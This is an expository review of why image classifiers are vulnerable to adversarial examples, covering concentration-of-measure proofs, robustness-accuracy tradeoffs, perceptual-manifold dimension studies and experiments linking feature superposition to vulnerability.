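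Large and varied training sets have not protected commercial models from attack either, as the transfer attacks on GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 showed. The growing number of published networks may even help attackers. *Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes attacks built on up to 64 public image classifiers and tested on seven others, including Swin and ConvNeXt models. The success rate varied predictably with the number of classifiers used, but when there were few, it depended heavily on which ones the attacker chose.

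Larger networks aren't reliably harder to fool, even with adversarial training. In *RobustBlack* (2024), AutoAttack succeeded 50.53% of the time against an adversarially trained ResNet-18 and 42.87% of the time against a much wider ResNet-50. The success rate of Square Attack, a black-box attack, fell from 20.58% to 15.09%, but some other black-box attacks worked equally well on both networks. Among networks with more advanced training, the larger versions of Swin and ConvNeXt resisted AutoAttack better than the smaller ones but were no harder to fool with black-box attacks.

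## Proofs about when adversarial examples must exist

Kindermans and Staats gave their networks nearly unlimited training pictures, and attackers could still fool them almost everywhere. This could be a fault in those networks or a problem for every classifier in high dimensions. Since 2018, theorists have proved that adversarial examples must exist for certain kinds of data. Some of these proofs cover every training set and training method, but they apply to photographs only if photographs meet their assumptions.

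### Concentration of measure

In a 32 × 32 colour picture of pure static, each of the 3,072 values is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A classifier labels a picture "light" if its average value is above one half and "dark" otherwise. Bright and dark values mostly cancel out, so the average of a typical picture differs from one half by only about 0.005. An attacker can change the label by moving every value by little more than one brightness level. The L2 length of this change is about 0.3, while two random pictures are typically more than 22 apart. With more pixels, random pictures would be further apart, but the distance to the boundary between the labels would still be about 0.3.

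Mathematicians call the general effect concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, any set that holds half of the probability lies close to almost everything else, whatever its shape. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, review the proofs that use this effect and give the standard definition:

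$$\alpha(\epsilon) = \sup\{\,1 - P(A_\epsilon) : P(A) \ge \tfrac12\,\}.$$

Here $A_\epsilon$ is the set of all points within distance $\epsilon$ of $A$. So $\alpha(\epsilon)$ is the largest share of points that can lie further than $\epsilon$ from a set with half the probability. For pictures of static, this share is at most $e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}$. The usual CIFAR-10 budget allows an L2 length of about 1.74, so fewer than one static picture in 10,000 can be further than that from such a set.

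A picture can be close to a boundary without being vulnerable in the usual sense. In the example, the classifier is always right, and an attacker who crosses the boundary turns a dark picture into a light one. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues explain that some proofs require the new label to be wrong for the altered picture, while others require only that it differ from the correct label of the original. The two definitions are nearly equivalent for small changes to photographs, but a theorem that uses the second can hold for a classifier that never makes a mistake.

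### Two spheres

In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues studied a problem with two classes, one on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a larger sphere with the same centre, both in 500 dimensions. A classifier that measured the distance from the centre would never be wrong. But if a trained classifier mislabels a small share $\mu$ of the inner sphere, an attacker can move a correctly labelled point along the sphere to a mislabelled one without changing its true class.

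On a sphere of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions, any one coordinate of a random point is roughly normal, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$. Almost all points therefore lie close to the equator, whichever direction we call north. The errors are furthest from the other points, on average, if they form a cap around one pole. Since the cap has a share $\mu$ of the sphere, it begins $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ standard deviations above the equator, where $\Phi$ is again the normal distribution function. For small $\mu$, the average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about

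$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt d}.$$

In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% limits the average distance to the nearest error to $2.33/\sqrt{500} \approx 0.10$. An error rate of one in a million raises the limit to $4.75/\sqrt{500} \approx 0.21$, so making ten thousand times fewer errors only doubles it. Both distances are small, since two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart. An average distance of 0.5 would require an error rate below one in $10^{28}$. The networks that Gilmer's team trained on this problem came close to the bound.

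If photographs were like these spheres, more training data would help very slowly, because even a large drop in test error would barely increase the distance from a typical photograph to the nearest error. But the proof assumes that each class fills its sphere evenly, which puts any small set of errors close to almost every other point. Photographs of cats might instead form separate clumps, and a network's errors could all fall among a few unusual pictures, far from the ordinary ones. The bound also doesn't apply to a classifier with no errors, and such a classifier exists for the spheres.

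### Proofs that cover every classifier

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi proved a result in 2018 for data from a smooth generator, which turns a list $z$ of independent normal random numbers into a picture. Smooth here means that changing $z$ by a distance $t$ changes the picture by at most $Lt$, for some constant $L$.

Suppose $z$ is a list of 100 numbers and a classifier divides the generated pictures into ten equally common classes. For any one class, the other nine hold 90% of the probability. By the concentration result for normal distributions, all but 0.05% of the probability lies within a distance of 2 from those nine classes. The exceptions for all ten classes add up to 0.5%, so at least 99.5% of the pictures can get a new label from a change of length 2 in $z$, which changes the picture by at most $2L$. By comparison, two random lists are typically about 14 apart. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin,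 in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, note that the same paper also shows that one change can fool two classifiers if both are accurate.

This assumption fits real pictures better than the spheres do, since some image generators turn random numbers into pictures. The weak point is $L$. A smooth generator can't jump from cats to dogs, so it must produce pictures in between, and an attacker may change what the picture shows near those. If the two classes are far apart, $L$ must be large somewhere between them, so a change of length $2L$ may be easy to see.

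Shafahi and colleagues, also in 2018, needed no generator. They considered any classifier that divides the cube of all possible pictures into regions. The pictures of class $i$ have a probability density that never exceeds $U_i$, and the classifier gives that class less than half of the cube. In the form that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues give, a random picture of the class is either mislabelled already or within an L2 distance $\epsilon$ of a different label, with probability at least

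$$1 - U_i\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}.$$

If the class were spread evenly over the cube, $U_i$ would be 1, and with $\epsilon = 1.74$ the probability would be more than 99.999%.

The theorem applies to every classifier, however good. It also applies to a person who assigns every picture to a class, since this divides up the cube too. If $U_i$ were moderate for photographs, tiny changes would alter the true class of almost every photograph. Tiny changes plainly don't do this, so $U_i$ must be enormous for photographs.

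### When each class occupies a tiny region

Pal, Sulam and Vidal turned this objection into a theorem in 2023. A class is localised, in the terms that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use, if nearly all of its probability lies in a set $S$ whose volume shrinks exponentially with the dimension:

$$\operatorname{Vol}(S) \le C e^{-ad}.$$

Pal's team proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localised, meaning concentrated in a tiny region of the input space. Localisation alone isn't enough, because two tiny regions can touch. If the regions are also far enough apart, a robust classifier does exist.

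Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured localisation in three sets of images: vegetable seeds, food, and the output of ten image generators. They fitted a box around each class, aligned with the directions in which its images vary most, and calculated the rate $\lambda = -\ln(\text{volume})/d$. For the seeds, the average rate was 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 × 96.

A rate of 0.80 in 3,072 dimensions means the box fills about $10^{-1067}$ of the cube. The density must then reach at least $10^{1067}$ somewhere, and the bound from Shafahi's team gives no guarantee until $\epsilon$ is about 28. This distance is greater than the typical distance between two random pictures. It corresponds to changing every value by about half of the brightness range, which is enough to turn any picture grey.

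The measurement is rough, because a box around the samples needn't contain every picture of the class. The seed collection has 300 pictures per class, which the team expanded to 30,000 by flipping, rotating, cropping and otherwise altering them. But a better estimate is unlikely to make the bound hold, because it fails by many orders of magnitude. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, and this alone confines photographs to a minute part of the cube. The team could not test whether the classes are far enough apart, which it describes as generally intractable for real pictures. The concentration proofs therefore leave open whether a robust image classifier can exist.

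### Larger pictures and chosen labels

The same team then tested the effect of dimension directly. They shrank each collection to four sizes, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, and trained 192 networks with four architectures, some with adversarial training or other defences. For each network, they measured the size of change that was enough to fool it on 90% of the pictures it had labelled correctly. These are the results for the most robust network at each size, converted from mean squared error:

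| Collection | Change per value, 64 × 64 | Change per value, 400 × 400 | L2 length, 64 × 64 | L2 length, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6 levels | 1.7 levels | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 4.5 levels | 1.9 levels | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Generated pictures | 2.2 levels | 0.4 levels | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples become easier to make as pictures get larger. The change per value did shrink, but the total L2 length rose in all three collections. Concentration in the cube would keep the length constant. If the extra pixels added no detail, as when Tanay and Griffin enlarged MNIST digits, the change per value would stay constant and the length would grow by a factor of 6.25. The photographs fall between these cases, perhaps because a larger photograph adds some real detail but also many pixels that resemble their neighbours.

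The team also extended the theorem of Shafahi's group to targeted attacks. Suppose the classifier gives the target class at least a share $V_0$ of the cube. To reach that class instead of just any other, the attacker needs an additional L2 length of about

$$\sqrt{\ln(1/V_0)/\pi}.$$

For a share of one thousandth, this is about 1.5, regardless of the number of pixels. Larger pictures are further apart, so the additional length matters less as pictures grow.

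In the experiments, targeted changes were on average 1.5 to 2 times as long as untargeted ones, and the ratio usually fell as the pictures got larger. For the hardest target class, the ratio reached about 2.5. The theorem probably doesn't explain the downward trend, because it assumes a bounded density, which the team's own measurements contradict. It also assumes that every class has a fixed share of the cube of possible images, almost all of which are static. A trained network may assign most static to a few labels, much as MetaMind's network labelled most altered digits as a 4 or an 8. The team leaves open whether high-dimensional geometry, the data or the networks cause the trend.

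### Why random noise misses the nearest error

The earlier calculation for linear scores showed that random noise rarely causes an error even when a misclassified input is nearby. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, 2015) proved that for linear classifiers, random changes have to be longer than adversarial ones to cause an error, by a factor that grows as $\sqrt d$.

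The exponential bound that Sutton and colleagues, from King's College London, Leicester and Edinburgh, proved for flat boundaries has a simple form. If a point lies at a distance $\epsilon$ from the boundary, a random change from a ball of radius $r$ crosses it with a probability of at most

$$\tfrac12\left(1 - \frac{\epsilon^2}{r^2}\right)^{d/2}.$$

For a CIFAR-10 picture and random changes up to ten times the distance to the boundary, this probability is about one in ten million. Yet at that size, 2,000 random changes were enough to fool the team's networks on 41% of the vulnerable pictures. So either the real boundaries are curved, or the errors were closer than the team's attack suggested. The second is quite possible, because the attack searched along only one gradient direction.

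The team also built a model in which an accurate classifier resists random noise but is vulnerable to attack. Two classes fill balls of radius 1 whose centres are 0.1 apart, and the classifier cuts halfway between them. In 10,000 dimensions, if the points are evenly spread, it mislabels fewer than one point in 500,000, because very few points in either ball lie past the cut. An attacker can fool it on all but about one point in 500,000 with a change of length 0.1. A random change of length up to 0.5 causes an error at most 0.4% of the time.

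This difference depends on a gap between typical points and the boundary. In a second model, the gap shrinks to zero as the dimension grows, and noise then causes errors at a steady rate. The two-ball model doesn't explain why networks make errors that people don't, because its classifier is already the best one possible and an attacked point ends up where both classes are about equally likely.

### A network compared with the best classifier

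Gao, Lu and colleagues at the University of Iowa (2024) asked how much worse a network is than the best possible classifier. In *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, they point out that even the best classifier does worse against an attacker than against noise, so the gap between attacks and noise can't by itself explain why networks are so fragile. The paper appeared at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026.

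In a two-dimensional version of one of their problems, class A consists of the points (8, 1) and (−2, 1), and class B of (2, −1) and (−8, −1). A linear network that outputs 1 for class A and −1 for class B must ignore the first input and copy the second, so a change of slightly more than 1 can fool it. But the closest points of different classes are about 4.5 apart, so a classifier that picks the class of the nearest known point withstands any change up to 2.2.

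In $d$ dimensions, the problem has $2^d$ points, one for each way of putting plus or minus signs on $d$ random vectors and adding them up. The label is the sign on the last vector. The network has to ignore the other vectors, so it can use only the part of the last one that is perpendicular to them. That part typically has a length of about 1, while the whole vector has a length of about $\sqrt d$. The network therefore withstands changes of a roughly constant size, while the nearest-point classifier withstands changes that grow as $\sqrt d$. More data can't help, because the network has already fitted every input that can occur.

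The team trained small linear networks on a version with 12 inputs. In 50 runs, 20 networks labelled all the training points correctly, and 18 of those used nearly the direction the theory predicts. For these 18, the change needed to fool the network averaged 36% of what the best classifier could withstand; the theory predicted 33%. The paper also reports good agreement for ImageNet networks.

For nonlinear networks, the argument is less complete. Gao and colleagues show that an attack can be much shorter than the direct path to the nearest picture of another class if the network's gradient points well away from that path and has a similar size along both routes. They don't prove that training produces such gradients. Xie, Yi and colleagues had already proposed in *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (2019) that classifiers are fragile because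 they compress their inputs, though they didn't analyse particular networks. Barsbey, Ribeiro and colleagues find in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* that compressible networks can have a few highly sensitive internal directions that an attacker can exploit.

In a University of Iowa announcement (2026), Lu says that fragility is a mathematical consequence of compression and isn't just due to non-robust features in the training data. The two explanations seem to overlap. In the two-dimensional example, the second input predicts the label perfectly and a small change can reverse it, so it fits Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a useful, non-robust feature. The network relies on this input partly because of the data and partly because no better linear function is available. The theorem shows that the data and the restriction to linear functions are together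 enough to cause fragility, but a result about linear networks is too narrow to support the phrase "the root cause" in the paper's title.

### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved in 2018 that for some data no classifier can be both accurate and robust. Suppose labels are +1 or −1 with equal probability. One reliable feature matches the label 95% of the time and is its opposite otherwise. There are also 10,000 weak features, each equal to 0.03 times the label plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51% of the time, but their average does 99.9% of the time.

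An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.06 can lower every weak feature of a +1 input by 0.06, which makes these features look exactly like those of a −1 input. A classifier that uses the average of the weak features then drops from 99.9% accuracy to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature stays at 95%, because the attacker can't move that feature from 1 to −1.

A better classifier can't avoid the conflict. Suppose one labels 99% of unaltered inputs correctly in each class. The reliable feature is wrongly +1 in 5% of the −1 inputs, and the classifier must still label at least four-fifths of these −1 to keep its errors down to 1%. But most attacked +1 inputs look the same as these, with a reliable feature of +1 and weak features that indicate −1. The classifier therefore labels at least four-fifths of those −1 too, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness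 and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) describes this as a result about linear classifiers, but the argument also applies to nonlinear ones.

The example shows how adversarial training could lower clean accuracy even with unlimited data, since it makes the classifier stop using weak features that do predict the label. This drop would be unavoidable in photographs only if an attacker could make one class look like another within the budget.

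Yang and colleagues checked this in 2020 by measuring the L∞ distances between training pictures of different classes. In CIFAR-10, the smallest was about 0.21, more than six times the usual budget of 8/255. When classes are more than twice the budget apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is both perfectly accurate and robust. Yang's team concluded that current training methods, rather than the data, cause the loss of accuracy.

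But they measured distances only between collected pictures, and the classes also include countless pictures that nobody has collected. Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks within 8/255 changed 7.3% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures so much that they no longer fit their labels, so the true classes do come closer together in places. Proving that a robust and accurate classifier exists also doesn't provide a way to learn it, and a classifier that compares the pixels of new pictures with those of known ones is far less accurate than a neural network.

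Adversarial examples may also exist because the classifiers are too simple. Fawzi had blamed them on classifiers not being flexible enough for the task. In 2019, Nakkiran described problems in which a complicated classifier can be both accurate and robust but no simple one can.

Morris and colleagues therefore allow every way of dividing the input space into two classes. They compare the boundary that minimises ordinary errors with the one that minimises errors under attack. Under mild conditions on the data, the two boundaries are at most a constant times $\epsilon$ apart if the ordinary boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times $\sqrt\epsilon$ apart if it has corners. So if the classifier is flexible enough and has unlimited data, defending against attacks with a small budget moves the boundary only slightly.

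We can conclude little from this about a network trained on real pictures. The constant can grow with the dimension, so the bound may be too loose to matter at CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions. The guarantee for finite data also requires between about $\epsilon^{-1.5d}$ and $\epsilon^{-3d}$ examples. If it requires $\epsilon^{-2d}$, then at $\epsilon = 8/255$ CIFAR-10 would need about $10^{9200}$ pictures. Even if pictures varied in only 20 dimensions, it would need about $10^{60}$.

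### Fitting noisy data smoothly

Flexibility requires parameters, and Bubeck and Sellke proved in 2021 how many a smooth function needs. Suppose there are $n$ training examples in $d$ dimensions, and some of the variation in their labels is pure noise. Roughly $n$ parameters are enough to fit them all. But a function with $P$ parameters that fits the labels more closely than the noise should allow must have a steepest slope of at least about

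$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{P}}.$$

To keep the slope moderate, $P$ has to be about $nd$, which is $d$ times as many parameters as fitting alone requires.

The reason is again concentration of measure. A smooth function is nearly constant over most of a high-dimensional sphere, so the chance that a given one matches a noisy label at a random point falls exponentially with $d$. The chance that it matches $n$ such labels falls exponentially with $nd$. The number of different functions in a family must therefore grow exponentially with $nd$ for the family to include one that matches all $n$ labels. Since the number of distinguishable functions in a family grows roughly exponentially with its number of parameters, it needs about $nd$ parameters.

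CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures with 3,072 dimensions each, so $nd$ is about 154 million. If the pictures effectively have only 20 dimensions, it is one million. The estimate is therefore too uncertain to determine how large a particular network should be, but it suggests why adversarial training needs larger networks than ordinary training, as Mądry and colleagues found. It also implies that collecting more pictures can make a network of fixed size less smooth if the network still fits all the noise in their labels. In Nakkiran's small example of this danger with black and white pictures, the network became fragile only after it had memorised the wrong labels.

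The law doesn't apply to a network that stops training before it fits the noise. It also bounds only the classifier's steepest slope, which could occur where there are no pictures. Having enough parameters doesn't by itself make a network smooth, since training still has to find one of the smooth functions.

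## Studies of what happens inside the network

The proofs cover whole families of classifiers, and most don't show what a particular trained network has learned. Researchers have studied this by building inputs that a network labels with confidence, by examining how its layers store features, and by measuring how far its decision boundaries are from real pictures.

### Confident labels for static

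In 2015, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune built images, without starting from photographs, that looked to people like static or abstract patterns. Networks assigned them to familiar classes with very high confidence. These aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense, because static has no correct label for an attack to preserve. But they show that a network applies a label such as "cat" to many images that don't show cats.

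Salvatore and colleagues tried to measure how much more. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class $c$ as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to the class with more than 90% confidence:

$$\{\,x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\,\}.$$

$D$ is the number of values in a picture, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. Each search for a member of this set starts from random static and repeatedly changes it in the direction that raises the probability of the class, clipping every value to the valid range. The search stops once the confidence passes 90%. This method is much like a targeted PGD attack without a starting photograph or a limit on the size of the change.

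They then estimated how many dimensions the samples occupy. One measure, the participation ratio, uses the variances $\lambda_j$ of the samples along perpendicular directions:

$$d_{\mathrm{PR}} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

If the samples vary equally in two directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 2. If they have a variance of 1 in one direction and 0.01 in each of a hundred others, the ratio is only about 4, because each low-variance direction adds little to it.

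The other measure compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In $d$ dimensions, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the nearest with probability $2^{-d}$, which is half the time on a line but about once in a million in 20 dimensions. A reliable estimate needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with $d$, so when $d$ is large this method gives only a lower limit.

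The participation ratios were:

| Network | Values per picture | Photographs of one class | Samples from the network's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 10 | about 3,060 |
| Most robust, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 10 | about 250 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | about 20 | over 130,000 |
| CLIP, small pictures | 3,072 | 10 to 11 | about 2,650 |
| CLIP, full-size pictures | 150,528 | about 20 | over 135,000 |

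The neighbour method gave an estimate of about 20 dimensions for CIFAR-10 photographs and at least 500 for the ordinary network's samples. Salvatore and colleagues call this gap exponential misalignment, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. They base their claim that every picture lies near every class on this gap.

For CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a phrase, the researchers replaced the confidence threshold with a minimum similarity of 0.6. Photographs of cats typically score only about 0.3 with a phrase such as "an image of a cat", and static scores about 0.25. The search found pictures above 0.6 for every phrase tried, and all of them looked like static. It also worked for the gibberish phrase "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg", whose samples had as many dimensions as those for "a photo of a bedroom". CLIP had learned from hundreds of millions of captioned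 pictures, so even a very large and varied training set left its behaviour on static almost unconstrained. However, the high threshold excludes most real photographs of cats, so the sampled region isn't simply what CLIP recognises as a cat.

### What the dimension figures measure

A simplified model makes the link between dimension and distance exact. The squared difference between two random values from 0 to 1 averages 1/6, so two random pictures have an average squared distance of $D/6 = 512$. Now suppose a class fills a flat region that extends without limit in $d$ directions and has no thickness in the others. Only the other $D-d$ directions contribute to the distance from a random picture, which gives an average squared distance of

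$$\frac{D-d}{6}.$$

With 3,060 dimensions, this is 2, a distance of about 1.4. With 20 dimensions, it is about 509, a distance of 22.6.

Salvatore and colleagues also limit the region's size, which adds a second, approximate term. With the sizes they assume, their formula gives a squared distance of about 11 for a full-dimensional region, but they report about 50. The model is therefore useful for the general trend but not for exact values.

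It also raises a difficulty for their argument that the most robust networks still fail because their classes have about 250 dimensions instead of 20. A class with 250 dimensions gives a distance of 21.7, almost as much as one with 20. If the flat model were right, these networks would already have gained nearly all the distance available.

A more serious objection is that the finished samples may still be almost pure static. Each search starts from static and stops at the threshold. If the threshold is close to every starting point, the search changes little, and the samples' dimension is mostly that of the static. A million samples of unaltered static would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, slightly below 3,072 because of chance variation. Salvatore and colleagues used up to a million samples and found about 3,060 for the ordinary network.

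Their appendices don't settle this. The variances of the ordinary network's samples cluster around 0.1, close to static's initial 1/12. The team also ran searches starting from photographs. The distances to the "truck" region were slightly shorter than from static, and networks with long distances from one starting point also had long distances from the other. But the team doesn't report the dimensions of the resulting samples. If the photographs barely changed, their participation ratio would presumably have stayed low, and the same network would have seemed to have a low-dimensional class.

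In the strict mathematical sense, the region has all 3,072 dimensions for every network, robust or not, because a small enough change to a confidently labelled picture always leaves the confidence above 90%. What people accept as a cat also extends a little in every direction, because a photograph of a cat with faint static added to every value still looks like a cat to them. The figure of 10 describes only the collected photographs.

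The finding about distance is more reliable. Starting from almost any image of static, a short search finds an image that an ordinary network confidently assigns to almost any chosen class, so the regions it classifies with high confidence extend into every part of image space.

Salvatore and colleagues also compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks. For the more robust networks, the samples spanned fewer dimensions, and the search moved further from static before reaching a class. The average squared distance rose from near zero for ordinary networks to about 600 for the networks whose samples spanned the fewest dimensions. Robust ImageNet networks showed the same trends. The paper gives no correlation coefficient, and the two results aren't independent, because a search that moves further has more opportunity to reduce the number of dimensions spanned by the static.

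The fixed threshold of 90% may also contribute, because it selects much more extreme inputs for a robust network. Ordinary networks are often more than 95% confident about test pictures they label correctly, while robust ones are usually 60% to 70% confident. The study also didn't test whether changing the dimension of a network's classes changes its robustness, so the comparison can't show that dimension is the cause.

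### How small interferences add up

Other studies examine how a layer stores what it has detected. Many researchers think of a feature, such as the presence of a wheel, as a direction in the space of the layer's values. A layer with 150 values has room for only 150 perpendicular directions. If it stores more features than that, which is called superposition, some directions must overlap, and a change in one feature slightly changes the layer's reading of others.

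Suppose a layer with 150 values stores a wheel feature and 200 others, each with an overlap of 0.05 or −0.05 with the wheel direction. The reading for wheels is

$$a_{\text{wheel}} + \sum_{i=1}^{200} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_{\text{wheel}}),$$

where $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ is its direction. A picture without wheels might contain ten of the other features at a strength of 1. Their effects mostly cancel and typically shift the reading by only about 0.16, so the network can learn to ignore readings below 0.3.

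An attacker can instead change all 200 features by 0.1 each, upward where the overlap is positive and downward where it is negative. The reading rises by

$$200 \times 0.1 \times 0.05 = 1,$$

as much as a real wheel would raise it, although he has not changed the wheel feature. This is the arithmetic that Goodfellow and colleagues applied to pixels, but with features instead.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied why training would produce this interference. They trained very small networks to compress a list of artificial features into fewer values and then rebuild it. When most features were present at once, the networks kept the most important ones on perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely present, the networks stored more features than they had dimensions. Two overlapping features then seldom occurred together,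 so the interference between them caused less error than dropping a feature would have.

As superposition formed, the networks also became more than three times as vulnerable to attack. Because these networks rebuilt their inputs instead of classifying them, vulnerability here means how much a small change to the input could increase the rebuilding error. Vulnerability closely tracked the number of features stored per dimension.

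Elhage and colleagues point out that this weakness may remain even with unlimited training data. If features are rare in the data, storing them in superposition is the best solution, and more examples don't change that. The cause would then lie partly in how often features occur together in the data, rather than in a shortage of examples. They were reluctant to guess how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in real networks.

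### Experiments on superposition

Gorton and Lewis repeated the test with 100 features and 20 hidden units. They trained 30 networks on data in which each feature was present between 10% and 100% of the time. Networks trained on rarer features stored more of them per dimension and were generally more vulnerable. Vulnerability dipped where the networks arranged features in opposite pairs, so it depends on how features are arranged as well as how many are stored.

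Changing how often features occur also changes the inputs on which researchers test the network. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should have made the networks with rare features look more robust, but they found the opposite. They also tested the reverse, adding adversarial training while keeping the data the same, and the networks stored fewer features per dimension. In one pair of networks they examined closely, the average overlap between features was about twice as large in the one trained without adversarial examples. Elhage and colleagues had seen a similar effect, but they needed attacks as large as 80% of the input's length to eliminate superposition.

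The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their remaining superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis suggest that some arrangements of overlapping features are easier to attack than others.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tried to predict attacks from the arrangement of features inside a network. They designed an artificial task in which each input value is evidence for one class and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. Because this rule is exact, they could recompute the correct label after every attack. Their networks were linear and compressed the evidence into a layer with fewer dimensions than classes.

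If $w_j$ is the direction that the network uses to score class $j$, the best small change for turning class $j$ into class $k$ is proportional to

$$W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j),$$

where $W_e$ is the matrix that maps the input into the narrow layer. The formula gives the attacker a reason to change evidence for classes that are neither $j$ nor $k$, wherever their directions overlap with $w_k - w_j$. The changes that PGD found had a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the prediction, on a scale where 1 means the same direction.

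That agreement is not very surprising, because the formula is the gradient of the difference between the two scores, and any gradient attack on a linear network should roughly follow it. Widening the layer until it had one dimension per class was more informative. The networks then stored the classes in perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attempted attacks produced no adversarial examples at any budget tried. Every change that altered the network's label also altered the correct label. With the width fixed, adding classes made the networks less robust.

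Stevinson and colleagues also varied which input features tended to occur together. When the features were unrelated, networks trained from different random starts arranged them differently, and an attack on one network fooled another only 5% of the time. When the correlations in the data left only one good arrangement, all the networks learned it, and the rate rose to 98%. So in this task, the data determined which features overlapped, and therefore whether networks shared their errors.

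### Superposition in image classifiers

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly. They used ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet, some in the ordinary way and others with adversarial training at L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. For each, they trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild a layer's values from a large set of learned directions, using only a few at a time. With the same number of active directions, the autoencoders rebuilt the layers of the more robust networks more accurately.

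Gorton and Lewis took this to mean that adversarial training had reduced superposition, and could think of no other explanation. Another possible explanation is that the robust networks' layers varied in fewer directions, perhaps because those networks ignore fine detail. A small number of active directions would then capture more of the variation even if the features overlapped as much as before. They rescaled the layers' values to a common range, but that doesn't rule out this explanation.

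They also counted how many of the autoencoder's directions became active in the last stage of the network. The average was 126 for unaltered pictures, 128 for pictures attacked with FGSM, and 351 for pictures attacked with PGD. The increase under PGD is what we would expect if an attack works by disturbing many features slightly, but FGSM caused almost no increase.

Stevinson and colleagues tested image classifiers by placing a narrow layer just before the class scores of vision transformers. They predicted the side effects of each attack from the overlaps between class directions. When an attack turned a truck into a car, for example, it also lowered the score for horse and raised the score for ship. They compared the predicted effects on such uninvolved classes with the actual ones:

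| Pictures | Dimensions in the narrow layer | Correlation between predicted and actual effects | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 0.89 | 58.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 0.59 | 87.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.16 | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 20 | 0.61 | 66.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 100 | 0.34 | 70.2% |

The prediction works best when the layer has two dimensions, but that is also where it is least likely to fail, because almost any movement from "truck" towards "car" has similar side effects on the other eight classes. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, the overlaps explained little of the attack's pattern on CIFAR-10.

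The team also trained networks without a narrow layer. A strong penalty on large weights reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. So the effect doesn't require an artificial bottleneck, though it was weak in the networks with a light penalty. These correlations describe the pattern of a successful attack, not how easily an attacker can fool the network.

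The causal evidence comes mostly from small artificial networks, where researchers changed the amount of superposition and saw robustness change. They also found that adversarial training changed superposition. In ResNet18, they changed only the training and inferred the effect on superposition from the autoencoders. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they could not directly reduce superposition in a real network to test whether it became more robust. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but may not be necessary, and that its importance probably differs between networks and attacks.

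### Gradients and images that people can recognise

Adversarial training also changes how the loss gradient looks when plotted as an image. The gradient usually looks like noise in an ordinary network, but in an adversarially trained one it tends to follow the parts of the picture that matter to people, as Stevinson and colleagues recount from earlier studies. The linear classifiers that Tanay and Griffin trained with a strong penalty on large weights behaved similarly.

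The samples that Salvatore and colleagues built from static allow a more demanding test, because the search must create an object instead of altering one. Samples from ordinary networks looked like static for every class. In a few classes of the most robust networks, the team could recognise the animal:

| Robust accuracy of the network | Class | Participation ratio | Recognisable samples? |
|---|---|---|---|
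| 43.2% | Frog | 3,016 | No |
| 43.2% | Dog | 1,397 | No |
| 60.0% | Dog | 307 | Yes |
| 60.0% | Horse | 289 | Yes |
| 71.1% | Horse | 140 | Yes |
| 71.1% | Dog | 133 | Yes |
| 71.1% | Deer | 80 | Yes |

The objection to the dimension figures is weak here. Static contains no outline of a horse, so when a search that starts from static produces one, the outline must come from what the network has learned. This is good evidence that adversarial training makes some classes depend on patterns that people also use.

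Even in the best networks, most classes still produced samples that the team could not recognise. In photographs, gradual changes in brightness across the image are much stronger than fine detail, while in static and in samples from ordinary networks the two are about equally strong. The robust networks' samples were between these extremes. The main directions in which their samples varied were also barely more similar to those of photographs than random directions would be. On ImageNet, the samples from robust networks contained recognisable textures and parts of objects.

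The team could not complete the search for two combinations of network and class, one of which involved Bartoldson and colleagues' network. It also had to add noise or momentum to the search for some robust networks, so it didn't sample every network in exactly the same way.

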